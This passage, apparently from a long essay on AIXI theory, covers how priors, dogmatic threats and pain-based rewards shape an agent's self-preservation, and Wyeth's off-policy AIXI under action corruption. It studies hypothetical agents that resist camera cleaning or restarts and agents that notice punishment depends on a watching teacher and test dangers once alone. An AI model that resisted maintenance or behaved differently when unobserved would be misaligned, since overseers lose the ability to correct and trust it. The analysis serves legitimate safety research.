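Bensinger fears that the false belief in hell would "leak out into other delusions", because the simplest programs that generate both ordinary physics and hell may differ in many unintuitive ways from the simplest ones that generate physics alone. For instance, the agent's history would also fit a program in which hell returns whenever the connection to the body is interrupted. An agent that took this program seriously might resist having its camera cleaned or its software restarted.

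Xia answers that a Solomonoff inductor will test such delusions and find them false. Bensinger replies that this contradicts the point of hell, which was to be so frightening that a good Bayesian would never dare to test it. If the fear spreads, it will keep the agent away from other things too. If it doesn't, the agent's tests should eventually lead it to the true account, in which humans put it in a hell chamber for a while and the chamber has nothing to do with anvils.

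Judging by the numbers from the earlier example, both outcomes can occur in the same agent. Suppose that several untried actions have the same payoffs as dropping the anvil, with hell in place of death. The agent tries an action if it thinks the probability of hell is below 4/9, and it discards the fears that turn out to be false. It doesn't try the other actions, so it never directly tests those fears. Xia could have an agent that corrects most of its delusions and still avoids anvils if the probability it gives to hell ends up above 4/9 for anvils and below 4/9 for camera cleaning, but the designer has no direct control over either probability.

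Bensinger also doubts that fear without understanding would be much use. He cites the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that an agent with almost any goal has an instrumental reason to stay alive. By this argument, almost any agent with realistic beliefs will fear death, but giving an agent that fear won't make its beliefs realistic. Bensinger therefore expects that if designers correct each new problem by adding another delusion, the agent will be fragile, especially in an environment they did not foresee.

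### A better prior instead of a patch

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, suggested a more general change, which was to give an ordinary expected-utility maximizer a better prior. Dai made the suggestion in a 2015 forum discussion of Leike and Hutter's result that reweighting can hold AIXI to almost any policy. Dai thought similar examples would also defeat an updateless agent, so the fault could not lie in AIXI's design. Dai instead blamed the prior, which can be universal without being good enough for making decisions.

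Dai had been looking for an answer to this question for some time. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* (2012), Dai asks whether Solomonoff induction is good enough for practical purposes, and whether complexity is subjective, since defining it requires choosing a universal machine. One commenter compared this to choosing a programming language for the sorting algorithm Quicksort. No one thinks that choice makes Quicksort's speed subjective. Another commenter thought that every language has some bias: English favours explanations that involve minds, while Turing machines favour worlds made of discrete cells.

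Some participants in the 2015 discussion expected that any ordinary language, such as C++, would avoid the trouble, because only a language designed to mislead the agent would cause it. They may be right about the extreme cases that Leike and Hutter construct. Their argument is less reassuring about anvils, because a single extra bit was enough to change the agent's choice in the two-environment example, and an ordinary language could make the fatal program one bit longer than the harmless one.

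Dai suggested that even if no prior is correct for everyone, there may be a "right prior for me" that designers could somehow extract and build into an AI. This is appealing for the anvil problem because the designer already expects the anvil to be fatal, and copying that belief into the agent would not deceive it. But the designer believes that the anvil will crush a computer, whereas AIXI needs a belief about which percepts and rewards will follow, so someone still has to translate the first belief into the second.

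One participant replied that there is no correct prior. On this view, all that matters is how much probability a prior gives to the actual universe, and we could only find a good one by testing priors against data, which would require a prior over priors. The participant was content to start with a reasonable prior, such as one that favours short LISP programs, and update it on evidence.

That reply works better for prediction than for survival. If two priors differ only about what happens when an anvil lands on the agent, the agent can't learn in time which one is right unless it finds indirect evidence about anvils.

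Another participant, who also rejected the idea of a single correct prior, accepted that some universal priors are better than others. They should all converge after enough supervised learning, but a ridiculous prior would take extremely long. Dai asked for a definition of the good ones and pointed out that nobody had proposed a prior known to become good after a fixed amount of guided exploration. The other participant also noted that giving an AI a formula for the right prior would not be enough, because a real machine cannot work out everything the formula implies and would at first act on a rough approximation. AIXI avoids this problem because it has unlimited computing power.

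### Beliefs or preferences?

The participant who objected to a single correct prior also pointed out that an agent's prior and its utility function are partly interchangeable. Suppose that an agent chooses a policy π to maximize

Σ_ν w_ν · U_ν(π),

where U_ν(π) is the utility of the policy in environment ν. Multiplying the weight w_ν by four and dividing U_ν by four leaves every term unchanged, so the agent makes the same choices. Later evidence does not upset the match, because Bayes's rule multiplies the terms by the same likelihoods either way.

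This means that a designer can produce the effect of a protective prior without changing any probabilities. Take the agent that gives "fatal" a probability of 1/3. Compared with carrying on, dropping the anvil gains 0.4 in the harmless environment and loses 0.5 in the fatal one. The expected gain is

2/3 × 0.4 − 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.1,

so the agent drops the anvil. Raising the probability of "fatal" to 2/3 turns the gain into a loss of 0.2. The designer could leave the probability at 1/3 and make everything that happens in the fatal environment count four times as much. The expected loss is then 0.4, exactly twice as large, and the agent ranks its options in the same order as it would with the altered prior. AIXI itself has no room for this, because it reads its rewards from its percepts on the same scale in every environment. It would need a utility function that can depend on the environment.

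An earlier essay, Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), leans towards an interpretation that fits this result. It considers four meanings for the weights on possible worlds: beliefs about which world is real, beliefs about which of many real worlds one is in, degrees to which the worlds are real, or measures of how much one cares about each world. Dai finds something arbitrary in all four. A prior should represent total ignorance, but a universal prior already contains information about which universal machine someone chose. Relying on instincts that evolution provided only moves the problem back, since evolution would need a prior of its own. Dai prefers the fourth reading because values are allowed to be arbitrary, but admits that it may just add another hard problem to those already classed as "values". A 2022 forum question, *What does "probability" really mean?*, reports the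 impression that many people prefer this reading, but expresses reservations about it.

If Dai's preferred reading is right, a protective prior need not contain a false belief. A designer who gives extra weight to worlds with deadly anvils has made the agent care more about those worlds. One commenter under Dai's essay asked why, if no fact settles which worlds deserve weight, we shouldn't adopt a "wishful thinking" prior in which everything turns out well. Another answered that people don't actually have this prior, since they also care about worlds where things go badly and want to act well in them. The same reasoning counts against adding weight to deadly anvils only because the resulting behaviour is convenient, since that gives the agent values the designer doesn't share.

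The danger's effects still spread if the designer writes it into the utility function instead of the prior, because the agent makes the same choices. In a comment on *The Problem with AIXI*, the reader christopherj proposed multiplying an agent's utility by zero if a certain computer stops working, or if certain bits change without first passing a sanity check. The agent would protect the computer without any concept of death, but christopherj expected it to behave as if it had a "genocidally dangerous fear of death". Another reader, Quill_McGee, thought it would probably leave the anvil alone but would not improve itself either.

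## What the theorems on bad priors show about protective ones

The definition of a universal prior leaves a designer free to choose one that treats certain actions as dangerous. Leike and Hutter used the same freedom to make AIXI misbehave. Their proofs show how tightly a prior can control what AIXI does, although they don't cover anvils. With one small change, the proofs also yield a prior that keeps AIXI away from actions the designer has specified.

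### Adding weight to one environment

The proofs build on the reweighting step described earlier, which Leike and Hutter state as Lemma 1. If a program can approximate the weights of ξ from below, and q and q′ are rational numbers with q greater than zero, q′ at least zero and q + q′ at most 1, then

ξ′ = qξ + q′ρ

is also a universal mixture, for any environment ρ in the class. Multiplying by q leaves every weight positive, and the new weights still add up to at most 1.

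The designer can make q as small as they like, provided it isn't zero. In one example, Leike and Hutter put 99.9% of the weight on an invented environment in which the first action decides between full reward forever and no reward forever, and the resulting prior still counts as universal.

### A prior that makes every action equal

The first bad prior, the *indifference prior*, applies to an agent that has a lifetime of m steps and doesn't care what happens afterwards. By Theorem 6, some universal mixture makes every policy optimal for such an agent.

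Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and U is an ordinary reference machine. Leike and Hutter build a second machine, U′, whose programs all begin with a key of m bits. U′ flips the agent's action at step t if bit t of the key is 1, then runs the rest of the program on U with these scrambled actions. The keys are all the same length, so they get equal weight. Whatever the agent does, every sequence of m scrambled actions is therefore equally likely. The agent expects the same percepts from every course of action, so it has no reason to prefer one to another.

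Suppose action 1 drops the anvil and action 0 leaves it alone. For every program in which dropping it is fatal, U′ has an equally long program in which leaving it alone is fatal. Experience doesn't help the agent tell these programs apart, because each bit of the key affects only one step and the next bit is always unknown. This prior keeps every hypothesis but removes all knowledge of which action is dangerous.

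A designer is unlikely to choose such a machine by accident. Leike and Hutter call it unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer. For an agent that lives for a million steps, the machine's shortest program would have to be over a million bits long. The theorem also stops applying if the designer extends the agent's life without changing the machine.

### The dogmatic prior

The dogmatic prior is more worrying. Let π be any computable policy, ξ any universal mixture and ε any number greater than zero. By Theorem 7, there is a universal mixture ξ′ under which the action π recommends is the only optimal one, as long as the agent has followed π so far and π's expected value under ξ is still greater than ε.

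1. Define an environment ν that copies ξ for as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, ν starts to send a blank observation and zero reward, and continues to do so forever. A program can check each action against π because π is computable, so ν belongs to the class.
2. Let ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. By the lemma, this is a universal mixture.
3. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give every percept the same probability. Bayes's rule multiplies both weights by the same factor, so their ratio never changes. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ.
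4. If the agent continues to follow π, ν and ξ agree about what happens, so π has the same value under ξ′ as under ξ, which is more than ε. If the agent departs from π, ν contributes nothing and ξ contributes at most its weight times 1. Departing is therefore worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

With ε = 0.01, the mixture is ½ν + 0.005ξ. The posterior weights are about 0.990 for ν and 0.0099 for ξ, and they stay there while the agent follows π. Any departure from π is worth at most 0.0099, even if it would bring full reward forever under ξ, so an agent that expects only 0.02 from π will still follow it.

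The agent keeps believing the threat because only a departure from π could show that it is empty, and the agent never risks one. After a billion steps of following π, the odds in favour of ν are still 100 to 1.

The agent can still learn a great deal while following π. A revised proof in Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), pairs every environment with a twin that behaves identically until the agent departs from π, then gives zero reward forever. Within each pair, the original gets a share ε of the weight and the twin gets 1 − ε. As evidence comes in, weight moves from pairs that predict badly to pairs that predict well, but the odds within each pair stay the same. With ε = 0.01, the agent could work out the physics of its laboratory in detail and still be 99% sure that any departure from π would end its rewards.

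A dogmatic prior can make AIXI perform very poorly. Leike and Hutter describe a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit and 0 for each mistake. If the policy π predicts one bit in three correctly, an AIXI that is dogmatic about π earns an average of 1/3 per bit, less than the 1/2 it would earn by tossing a coin.

The guarantee no longer holds once π's expected value under ξ is 0.01 or less. AIXI learns the value of its own course of action, so it will find out if π yields almost no reward. The theorem doesn't imply that the agent will then try something else, even though it would have little to lose. If following π is worth 0.008 and the best alternative is worth 0.5 under ξ, that alternative is worth only about 0.005 in the full mixture, so the agent stays with π.

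A designer can postpone the lapse by choosing a smaller ε. A universal mixture never gives a policy a value of zero, because some environment in it always rewards that policy. There are only finitely many possible histories of up to k steps, so the designer can set ε lower than π's value after any of them. The agent then follows π for k steps regardless of what happens. If each reward counts 1% less than the one before, the first 459 steps carry more than 99% of the total weight. Corollary 8 uses this idea to show that, for any computable policy, the designer can bring AIXI's value as close as they like to that policy's value in every environment. Corollary 9 shows that, if the agent has a finite lifetime, then for any policy some universal prior makes it the only optimal one for the agent's entire life.

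### Turning the proof to self-preservation

Leike and Hutter's threat forces the agent to follow a complete policy, but a designer who wants to protect a computer only needs to rule out some actions. The following argument adapts their proof and does not appear in their paper.

Let D be a *forbidden set*, made up of pairs of a history and an action. D must be computable, which means that some program can decide whether any given action is forbidden after any given history. Define an environment ν_D that copies ξ until the agent takes an action in D and pays zero reward forever after that. Then mix it with ξ as before:

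ξ_D = ½ν_D + (ε/2)ξ.

Suppose the agent has avoided D so far. Then ν_D and ξ have given the same probability to everything it has seen, so their weights are still 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). An action in D is worth at most ε/(1 + ε). A policy that never enters D has the same value in ν_D as in ξ, so it also has that value in the mixture. If at least one such policy is worth more than ε, no action in D is optimal, because that policy's next action is better.

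In the running example, the standard mixture gave "fatal" a probability of 1/3, which made dropping the anvil worth 0.6 and carrying on worth 0.5. If dropping the anvil is in D and ε is 0.01, the probability of zero reward after the drop rises to about 0.993 and the value of dropping falls to about 0.006, while carrying on is still worth 0.5.

The agent keeps much more freedom than under the dogmatic prior. It ranks the policies that avoid D just as an unaltered AIXI would, and the designer doesn't need to know which is best. Every hypothesis also keeps some weight, whereas Xia's plan deletes the hypotheses with happy endings.

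The belief the designer installs is mostly harmless if D contains only fatal actions. With rewards between 0 and 1, endless zero reward has the same value as death. The agent may wrongly expect a series of blank screens after the anvil lands, but it is right about how much reward it will get. The belief misleads it about reward only for the harmless actions in D. If switching off the lights is in D, the agent will avoid the switch needlessly. The protection also survives Solomonoff normalization, as death states do.

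The theorem leaves several gaps:

- D is as hard to write down as Xia's set of warning signs, and it also has to deal with motor commands. For a robot arm, the relevant command might be "open the gripper", which is harmless unless the gripper is holding an anvil above the computer.
- An anvil that falls off a shelf is not an action. ν_D gives the agent no extra reason to move out of the way unless D also forbids staying put under a falling anvil.
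- The guarantee lapses if every policy that avoids D is worth ε or less. A robot locked in a room where it expects almost no reward might still drop the anvil.

### The same proof with the anvil on the other side

Now let π be the policy of carrying on until step 10 and then dropping the anvil. This policy is computable, so Theorem 7 applies to it too. The environment ν now gives zero reward forever if the agent *fails* to drop the anvil.

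Suppose that ξ is already strongly protective and assigns "fatal" a probability of 98%. Under ξ, dropping the anvil is worth 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 and carrying on is worth 0.5. With ε = 0.01, the agent uses the mixture ½ν + 0.005ξ. Dropping the anvil is still worth 0.018, because ν and ξ agree while the agent follows π, but carrying on is worth only 0.0099 × 0.5, or about 0.005. The agent therefore drops the anvil despite believing that this is 98% likely to be fatal, because it is about 99% sure that refusing would end its rewards.

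If ξ gave the danger even more weight, the designer would only have to choose a smaller ε. Every universal mixture gives the policy some positive value, so a small enough ε always exists. The designer could also get the agent to drop the anvil by adding weight to an environment that gives full reward forever once the anvil lands. If that environment holds more than half the weight, dropping the anvil is worth more than 0.5 and the agent prefers it to carrying on.

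A universal prior can therefore protect the machine or lead the agent to destroy it, so universality alone does not guarantee survival. More generally, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) point out in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that whether AIXI avoids traps or heads into them depends on its prior.

The standard ways of grading agents don't favour the protective prior either. The *Legg-Hutter intelligence* of a policy is its value in a universal mixture at the start of the agent's life, and AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own mixture. But Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI with a different universal prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum (Corollary 13). They also show that, for any computable policy, the mixture can be chosen to put its score arbitrarily close to the maximum (Corollary 15). Their example is a policy of doing nothing, but the result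 also applies to a policy of dropping the anvil immediately.

AIXI is also *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But every policy is Pareto optimal (Theorem 18), including the one that drops the anvil, because wherever two policies differ, some environment rewards the choice of one and punishes the choice of the other.

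### Defect or built-in knowledge?

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of reference machine. They found no existing optimality result showing that AIXI performs well whatever machine the designer picks. They attribute this dependence to a lack of exploration, which leaves the prior's biases in place. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also treats the dogmatic prior as a real limit on AIXI's optimality and suggests adding exploration to reduce the problem.

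Wyeth accepts the theorems but doesn't consider them a serious obstacle to the theory. On this view, choosing a reference machine naturally builds in some knowledge, and there is no reason to expect a prior of pure ignorance. Wyeth also thinks an agent can reasonably refuse an experiment it judges too risky. AIXI still learns to predict the results of its actions, so people can correct its misconceptions by giving it a suitable history instead of leaving it to explore on its own.

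Wyeth's reading suits a designer who wants to encode a true belief about anvils, but the same mathematics applies whether the belief is knowledge or dogma. The prior that protects the computer has the same form as the one that destroys it, and each agent is optimal under its own prior. We need a standard from outside the agent to judge one better than the other.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) proposes such a standard. It would judge an agent's policy by the beliefs of the designer or a third party. It makes little sense to grade the policy by a prior that the designer gave the agent, because that prior is one component of the agent's algorithm. By the proposed standard, the self-destructive agent fails if the designer believes that anvils crush computers. The standard also counts against a protective prior if the prior forbids many actions that the designer believes are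 harmless.

### Would an ordinary reference machine be this bad?

Some participants in the 2015 discussion expected an ordinary programming language to avoid such extreme cases. A rough calculation supports them. The threat in the dogmatic prior takes extra code in such a language, because the program has to describe the policy π, check each action against it and switch to zero reward when the agent deviates from π.

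Suppose the threatening environment ν takes 20 bits to describe. An ordinary mixture then gives it roughly a millionth of the total weight. The dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01 gives ν a hundred times the weight it gives ξ. To produce that prior, the reference machine would have to raise ν's relative weight by a factor of about 100 million, or 27 bits. There is no reason for an ordinary language to single out one arbitrary policy in this way. It also has equally short programs that reward the agent for leaving π, which work against the threat.

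For the same reason, a designer can't rely on an ordinary machine to supply the protective prior. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that a standard universal prior already contains a close relative of ν_D for any event that a program can detect. They combine a program that fits the agent's history with one that detects the event. When the event occurs, the combined program switches permanently to the lowest possible reward. Past data can't be evidence against the switch, because the switch makes no difference until the event first occurs.

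The probability of this outcome is at least 2^(−k), where k is the length of the shortest program that recognises the event, plus a constant. If k is 20, the theorem guarantees a probability of only about one in a million, far below the 4/9 needed to deter the agent in the anvil example. Ebtekar and Cohen solve this by letting the agent consider a reward as low as −L, although real rewards stay between 0 and 1. If L is about two million, a one-in-a-million chance is enough to bring the expected value of triggering the event down to −1. This works for an ordinary universal prior, but it deters the agent from harmless new events as well as dangerous ones.

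An ordinary machine might also come with threats that nobody put there. Paul Christiano has argued that the universal prior is "malign" because some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings in those universes might try to influence anyone who uses the prior to make predictions. These beings could give an agent misleading reasons to avoid some actions or take others. Wyeth was sceptical of this argument, but in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* finds it plausible, though needlessly complicated as an example of how a bad prior can prevent exploration.

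### The search for a natural machine

A test that separates natural reference machines from rigged ones would help. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller illustrates the difficulty with a string of a million random bits. An ordinary machine gives the string a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine prints the string when its input is 0 and otherwise passes everything after an initial 1 to the ordinary machine. This machine is also universal, but it gives the string a probability of more than one half.

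The rigged machine needs only one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, while the ordinary one needs about a million bits to imitate the rigged one. One might therefore require a reference machine to have short interpreters in both directions. This would rule out Müller's rigged machine, but also the indifference prior for a long-lived agent, since imitating the ordinary machine on U′ takes m bits.

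Requiring short interpreters would not rule out the dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine can imitate the ordinary one using 7 extra bits. For the ordinary machine to imitate the dogmatic one, the interpreter has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy π and the number ε, which takes very little code if the policy is as simple as "always drop the anvil". Leike and Hutter object more generally that interpreters are short or long only relative to some machine, so the designer would still have to choose the machine to compare the others with.

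Müller tried to avoid choosing a universal machine by weighting each one according to how easily the others imitate it. He used a random walk that starts at any universal machine. Each random input bit moves the walk to the machine that behaves as the current one would after reading that bit. If that machine is not universal, the walk uses the other bit. Machines that others imitate easily should come up more often, and the long-run share of time spent at each machine could serve as its natural weight.

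These shares do not exist. Müller proves that the walk can continue forever along a chain of machines, each of which mostly imitates slightly modified copies of itself. Some restricted sets of machines do have well-defined shares, but there is no natural way to choose between the sets, because renaming the outputs of every machine in a set by a fixed computable rule gives another set with exactly the same pattern of imitation. Müller argues that this ambiguity will make any other attempt to remove the dependence on the machine fail too.

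In the anvil problem, the renaming rule could swap zero reward and full reward in every output that follows a falling anvil. This would turn a machine with short programs for death into one with short programs for endless reward. The pattern of imitation would be the same for both, so we could not use it to decide which machine was natural.

Averaging over all universal machines doesn't avoid the choice either. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) studies a predictor that gives every universal machine a weight and mixes their predictions. Young proves that for any positive weights a program can approximate from below, these averages are exactly the universal mixtures we already had. The designer has to choose the weights instead of a machine, and some weights give a dogmatic prior again.

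For a computable agent, the choice of machine can matter even if it leaves all the weights unchanged. AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, uses a policy only if it can find a proof that the policy earns at least the value claimed for it. Leike's thesis describes a *Gödel prior* that blocks every such proof. At step k, the machine first spends k steps searching for a contradiction in arithmetic, and if it finds one, it outputs a value that no policy could have. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds, so the machine behaves like an ordinary one. But arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so AIXItl can't verify any policy and never acts. A guarantee about the weights, such as the one for the forbidden set, may therefore hold for AIXI but not for AIXItl.

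*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) finds a related conflict between two claims used to defend Solomonoff's method: that the choice of machine doesn't matter in the long run, and that computable approximations make up for the method being uncomputable. The paper argues that defenders can't make both claims, because no computable approximation behaves like the original in the long run. In any case, an agent with an anvil could destroy itself before a long-run guarantee was any help.

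*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) agrees that nobody has settled on a definition of a natural machine, but suggests making the choice of machine matter less by putting our existing knowledge, perhaps including all of science, in front of the data. After that much input, the predictions should hardly depend on the machine.

Having the agent read an introduction would not remove a dogmatic threat. ν copies ξ on every page the agent reads, so reading leaves the odds between them at 100 to 1. Reading can weaken the threat's effect only by convincing the agent that π is nearly worthless. With an ordinary machine, which has no such threat built in, the introduction could teach the agent the physics it needs to know before it gets near an anvil.

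## The view that teaching the agent is enough

A designer with an ordinary reference machine could leave the prior alone and teach the agent about damage before giving it the means to damage itself. Parents do much the same for children. One reader of *The Problem with AIXI* remarked that children make anvil-like mistakes too, and survive only because their parents take precautions and watch them constantly.

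### A childhood for AIXI

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI as its brain. Its reward would combine approval from teachers with a measure of its own "well-being", such as its battery level and the condition of its body parts. The robot would start with almost no knowledge of our world, so it would need a teacher at first to keep it from running out of battery. Hutter thinks even a crude teacher can be enough if the rewards lean in the right direction.

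In the same article, Hutter writes that AIXI would probably kill itself if its upbringing led it to expect maximal reward forever afterwards, and probably would not if it expected minimal reward. He leaves open whether an agent can learn self-preservation or must have part of it built in.

Hutter has been more confident in conversation. According to Wyeth, he has always insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head, because people historically believed in a soul separate from the body and mostly got along fine. A commenter under *The Problem with AIXI* who had also discussed this with Hutter reports the further argument that an agent writing on paper can see its own hand holding the pen, so it can build a model of its hardware by watching itself through its camera. The model might leave out only the part that produces and stores its actions.

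Readers of Wyeth's account objected that people who believed in souls also felt pain. One pointed out that people who cannot feel pain seriously injure themselves, for example by walking on an injured foot until it turns septic. The human example therefore supports combining teaching with pain, which evolution had provided before any teaching began. Wyeth agreed that something like pain would be wise. Without it, engineers would have to keep AIXI from damaging itself until it knew enough to look after its hardware.

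An anonymous AIXI specialist, who commented on an earlier essay by Bensinger, defended teaching at greater length. The specialist conceded that AIXI cannot fully understand its own workings, but noted that people can't either. Any learner, even one that knows its own algorithm, may drop an anvil on itself before it learns that anvils are dangerous. The specialist therefore argued that designers should treat AIXI as adults treat children, giving it very bad rewards, and deceiving it if necessary, whenever it starts to try something dangerous, and later teaching it to do some dangerous things safely. The specialist thought this might be easier than raising a teenager, because AIXI explores no more than is strictly rational, but admitted that it might be very hard to keep up over long periods.

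However, what is rational for AIXI depends on its prior. In the running example, an agent that gives "fatal" a probability of 1/3 acts rationally when it drops the anvil. To prevent this, the teacher has to change that probability or the payoffs.

### How pain changes the calculation

The designers give the agent a form of pain by connecting sensors in the robot's body to its reward, so that heat, pressure or a low battery lowers the reward. They don't have to explain to AIXI what its body is. The agent receives these signals long before it can interpret them, and it learns to avoid whatever triggers them.

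The punishment has to be large enough. Suppose that each reward counts 1% less than the one before, and take an agent that is certain the anvil is harmless. Carrying on is worth 0.5 and dropping the anvil is worth 0.9. If training has convinced the agent that dropping an anvil first brings n steps of zero reward, dropping it is worth only

0.9 × 0.99^n.

Ten steps of pain reduce the value to about 0.81, and the agent still drops the anvil. The value falls below 0.5 after 59 steps of pain, or after 69 if the agent expects full reward forever afterwards.

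One of Bensinger's objections to reward training is that small, passing punishments do not teach an agent to fear a permanent loss. If AIXI suspects a large reward lies at the bottom of a cliff, a few mild punishments near the edge won't stop it from jumping. Xia suggests punishments that grow without limit as the agent approaches the edge. Bensinger answers that unlimited stakes would expose the agent to *Pascal's mugging*, in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff dominates every decision. Xia then proposes a very large but limited punishment, which Bensinger estimates might have to equal all the reward the agent could earn up to its horizon. He concedes that this would keep AIXI from destroying itself, but warns that fear of the punishment might then dominate everything it does.

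With rewards between 0 and 1, a punishment can be smaller than that and still work. No gamble can be worth more than 1, so an agent whose ordinary life is worth 0.5 will refuse any gamble that it expects to take away at least half of its discounted future. The 69 steps take away that much. However, the agent will also avoid harmless things if it expects the same punishment for them.

Pain also has to come before the damage, and Bensinger points out that some dangers give no warning. Designers can keep a robot away from cliffs by punishing it for going near them, but this won't work for a robot that rescues mountain climbers, because it has to work at the edge and get every movement right. The specialist's later lessons in doing dangerous things safely would matter more for that robot than the early punishments.

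### What the agent learns from a punishment button

Hutter's simplest teacher is a person who watches AIXI and presses a button to reward or punish it. In Xia's version, the teacher lowers the reward a little when AIXI starts to lift the anvil over its head, and raises it as AIXI moves away from the rim of a volcano.

Bensinger objects that this teaches AIXI only what the programmers think is deadly. If AIXI meets an unusual danger that the programmers would not notice, it may correctly predict that nobody will press the button, and so it won't care about the danger. Xia replies that a Solomonoff inductor is good at generalizing. If eight deadly things each produced an "ow" as they came closer, it should predict that the ninth will too. A later reader made the argument in terms of program length, saying that a program that punishes all damage to the body is shorter than one that lists fire,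 lava, acid and sharks and then makes an exception for anvils.

The reader's argument is sound, but it doesn't address the competing rule Bensinger has in mind, which is "People press the button when they see something they consider dangerous." This rule also covers fire, lava, acid and sharks, needs no exception for anvils, and is true. It differs from the intended rule only on dangers that people overlook, and lessons given by people contain no examples of those.

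Another weakness of the button is that AIXI can see who presses it. AIXI notices that the teacher's hands move towards the button just before each punishment, and suspects that there will be no punishment when the hands are gone. Bensinger expects a good Bayesian to test this suspicion as soon as it is alone. Nothing will happen when it approaches the cliff unsupervised, which will confirm the suspicion.

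Suppose the agent still believes that the anvil is harmless but expects 100 steps of zero reward if someone punishes it for dropping the anvil. Dropping it is then worth about 0.33 with the punishment and 0.9 without. The agent refrains only if it thinks the probability of punishment is above about 70%. Its estimate could easily fall below that when the laboratory is empty.

Automatic sensors address much of both objections. They react to heat or pressure whether or not anyone is watching, so the simplest explanation of the agent's pain involves its body, not its teachers' opinions. But designers still choose where to put the sensors, and a sensor crushed by an anvil sends no pain signal. Hutter's suggestion to reward the robot for being in good condition helps with the second problem. If the sensors send a positive signal while the robot is undamaged, crushing a sensor or cutting its wire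 stops the signal, and the reward falls to zero. Engineers could demonstrate this safely by briefly unplugging a sensor.

One of Bensinger's readers argued that pain works well enough for humans, so it should for AIXI too. Bensinger replied that pain doesn't stop people from texting while driving, and that humans also rely on reasoning about death in the abstract. He expected an agent that couldn't do this to need a lot of improvised supervision. The reader still disagreed, arguing that people accept some risk of harming themselves whenever reducing it would mean giving up too much.

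### Showing the agent its own hardware

Teachers can also try to change what AIXI believes. Xia proposes a long period of barely safe experiments in a controlled room. For example, the engineers hold a magnet to fuse 32, and AIXI sees its right arm slow down. Xia would also let AIXI inspect itself through a scanner that reads the state of its transistors. After enough of this, AIXI should have an accurate model of its hardware, and the engineers can set it free.

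Bensinger replies that AIXI could predict the scanner's readings perfectly and still assume that its future actions will follow from its own calculation, because its definition contains that assumption. The specialist thought this was less of a problem. The environment might change after step 718 so that choosing one action has the effect of another. For example, AIXI might choose to stretch out its left arm and see its right arm move. If a program can describe the change, the altered world is still in AIXI's class of environments.

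One of Bensinger's readers went further and suggested that AIXI might discover a large computer, which the reader called BRAIN, whose outputs always match AIXI's choices. AIXI could make a trivial change to BRAIN to test whether it controls the robot, and would then have a reason to maintain it. Bensinger answered that AIXI would treat BRAIN as a useful tool, and that people experiment less carefully on tools than on themselves. The reader thought BRAIN was valuable enough for AIXI to treat carefully, since without it AIXI's choices could no longer affect what AIXI perceived.

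These replies assume that AIXI can detect a mismatch between what it chose and what its body did. Wyeth found that whether it can depends on a detail that AIXI's usual definition does not specify.

### AIXI after someone has tampered with it

The usual definition specifies what AIXI does only after histories that its own choices could have produced. Tampering produces *off-policy* histories, which contain an action AIXI would not have chosen. The obvious way to extend the definition to these histories is to take the recorded actions as given and pick the best action from there. Wyeth compares this to taking over a video game from a friend who has been playing badly, where the friend's mistakes are not evidence about the rules of the game.

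In a simple example, AIXI controls a robot with a lever. Pushing the lever left gives a reward of 1 and pushing it right gives 0, so AIXI always chooses left. A magnet near the robot's chip turns one in five of these choices into a push to the right. This is *action corruption*, interference that makes the executed action differ from the chosen one.

After 100 pushes, AIXI's record shows about 80 pushes to the left, all rewarded, and 20 to the right, all unrewarded. The rule "left gives a reward of 1, right gives 0" fits this record perfectly. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that AIXI has prior beliefs only about the environment. Its hypotheses take actions as inputs and don't predict them, so the 20 pushes to the right need no explanation. AIXI still expects a reward of 1 from its next choice of left, so it would see no benefit in an offer to remove the magnet.

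Wyeth's alternative ignores the recorded actions. At every step, the agent uses its memory of percepts to work out what it would have chosen from the beginning:

a*_t = π(a*_1 e_1 … a*_(t−1) e_(t−1)).

Here π is the ordinary AIXI policy with a fixed rule for breaking ties. The agent computes its first choice a*_1, combines it with the first percept to get a*_2, and continues this way to the present. It then acts as AIXI would after this reconstructed history. Wyeth calls the resulting policy π_off. Recomputing the past slows an approximation by a factor of about t, but doesn't make the policy any more uncomputable than AIXI.

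In the lever example, the reconstructed history contains 100 choices of left, 20 of which went unrewarded, so the simple rule no longer fits. The agent needs a hypothesis such as "left gives a reward of 1 unless the magnet interferes", and it then expects removing the magnet to raise its average reward from 0.8 to 1.

### The theorem

Let f(a′ | a) be the probability that the robot executes action a′ when the agent chooses a. (In general, f can also depend on the earlier executed actions and percepts.) For any environment μ, Wyeth defines a *corrupted environment* μ_f that includes the interference:

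μ_f(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t) = Σ_a′ μ(e_1…e_t ‖ a′_1…a′_t) · f(a′_1 | a_1) · … · f(a′_t | a_t).

The sum runs over all sequences of actions the robot might have executed. In Wyeth's comparison, a friend in another room has hacked the controller and sometimes changes the player's moves. To the player, these changes are part of the game. If μ is in AIXI's class and a program can compute f, then μ_f is in the class too.

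Write f∘π_off for the policy that results when someone corrupts the actions of π_off. The theorem implies that

value of f∘π_off in μ = value of π in μ_f.

So the corrupted agent earns in the real world exactly what an uncorrupted AIXI would earn in a world with the interference built in. This holds because π_off reconstructs AIXI's choices from the percepts alone, so the two choose the same action after the same percepts. In both cases, f then determines the executed action and μ determines the next percept. Every sequence of percepts, which include the rewards, therefore has the same probability in both cases. For the lever, both values are 0.8.

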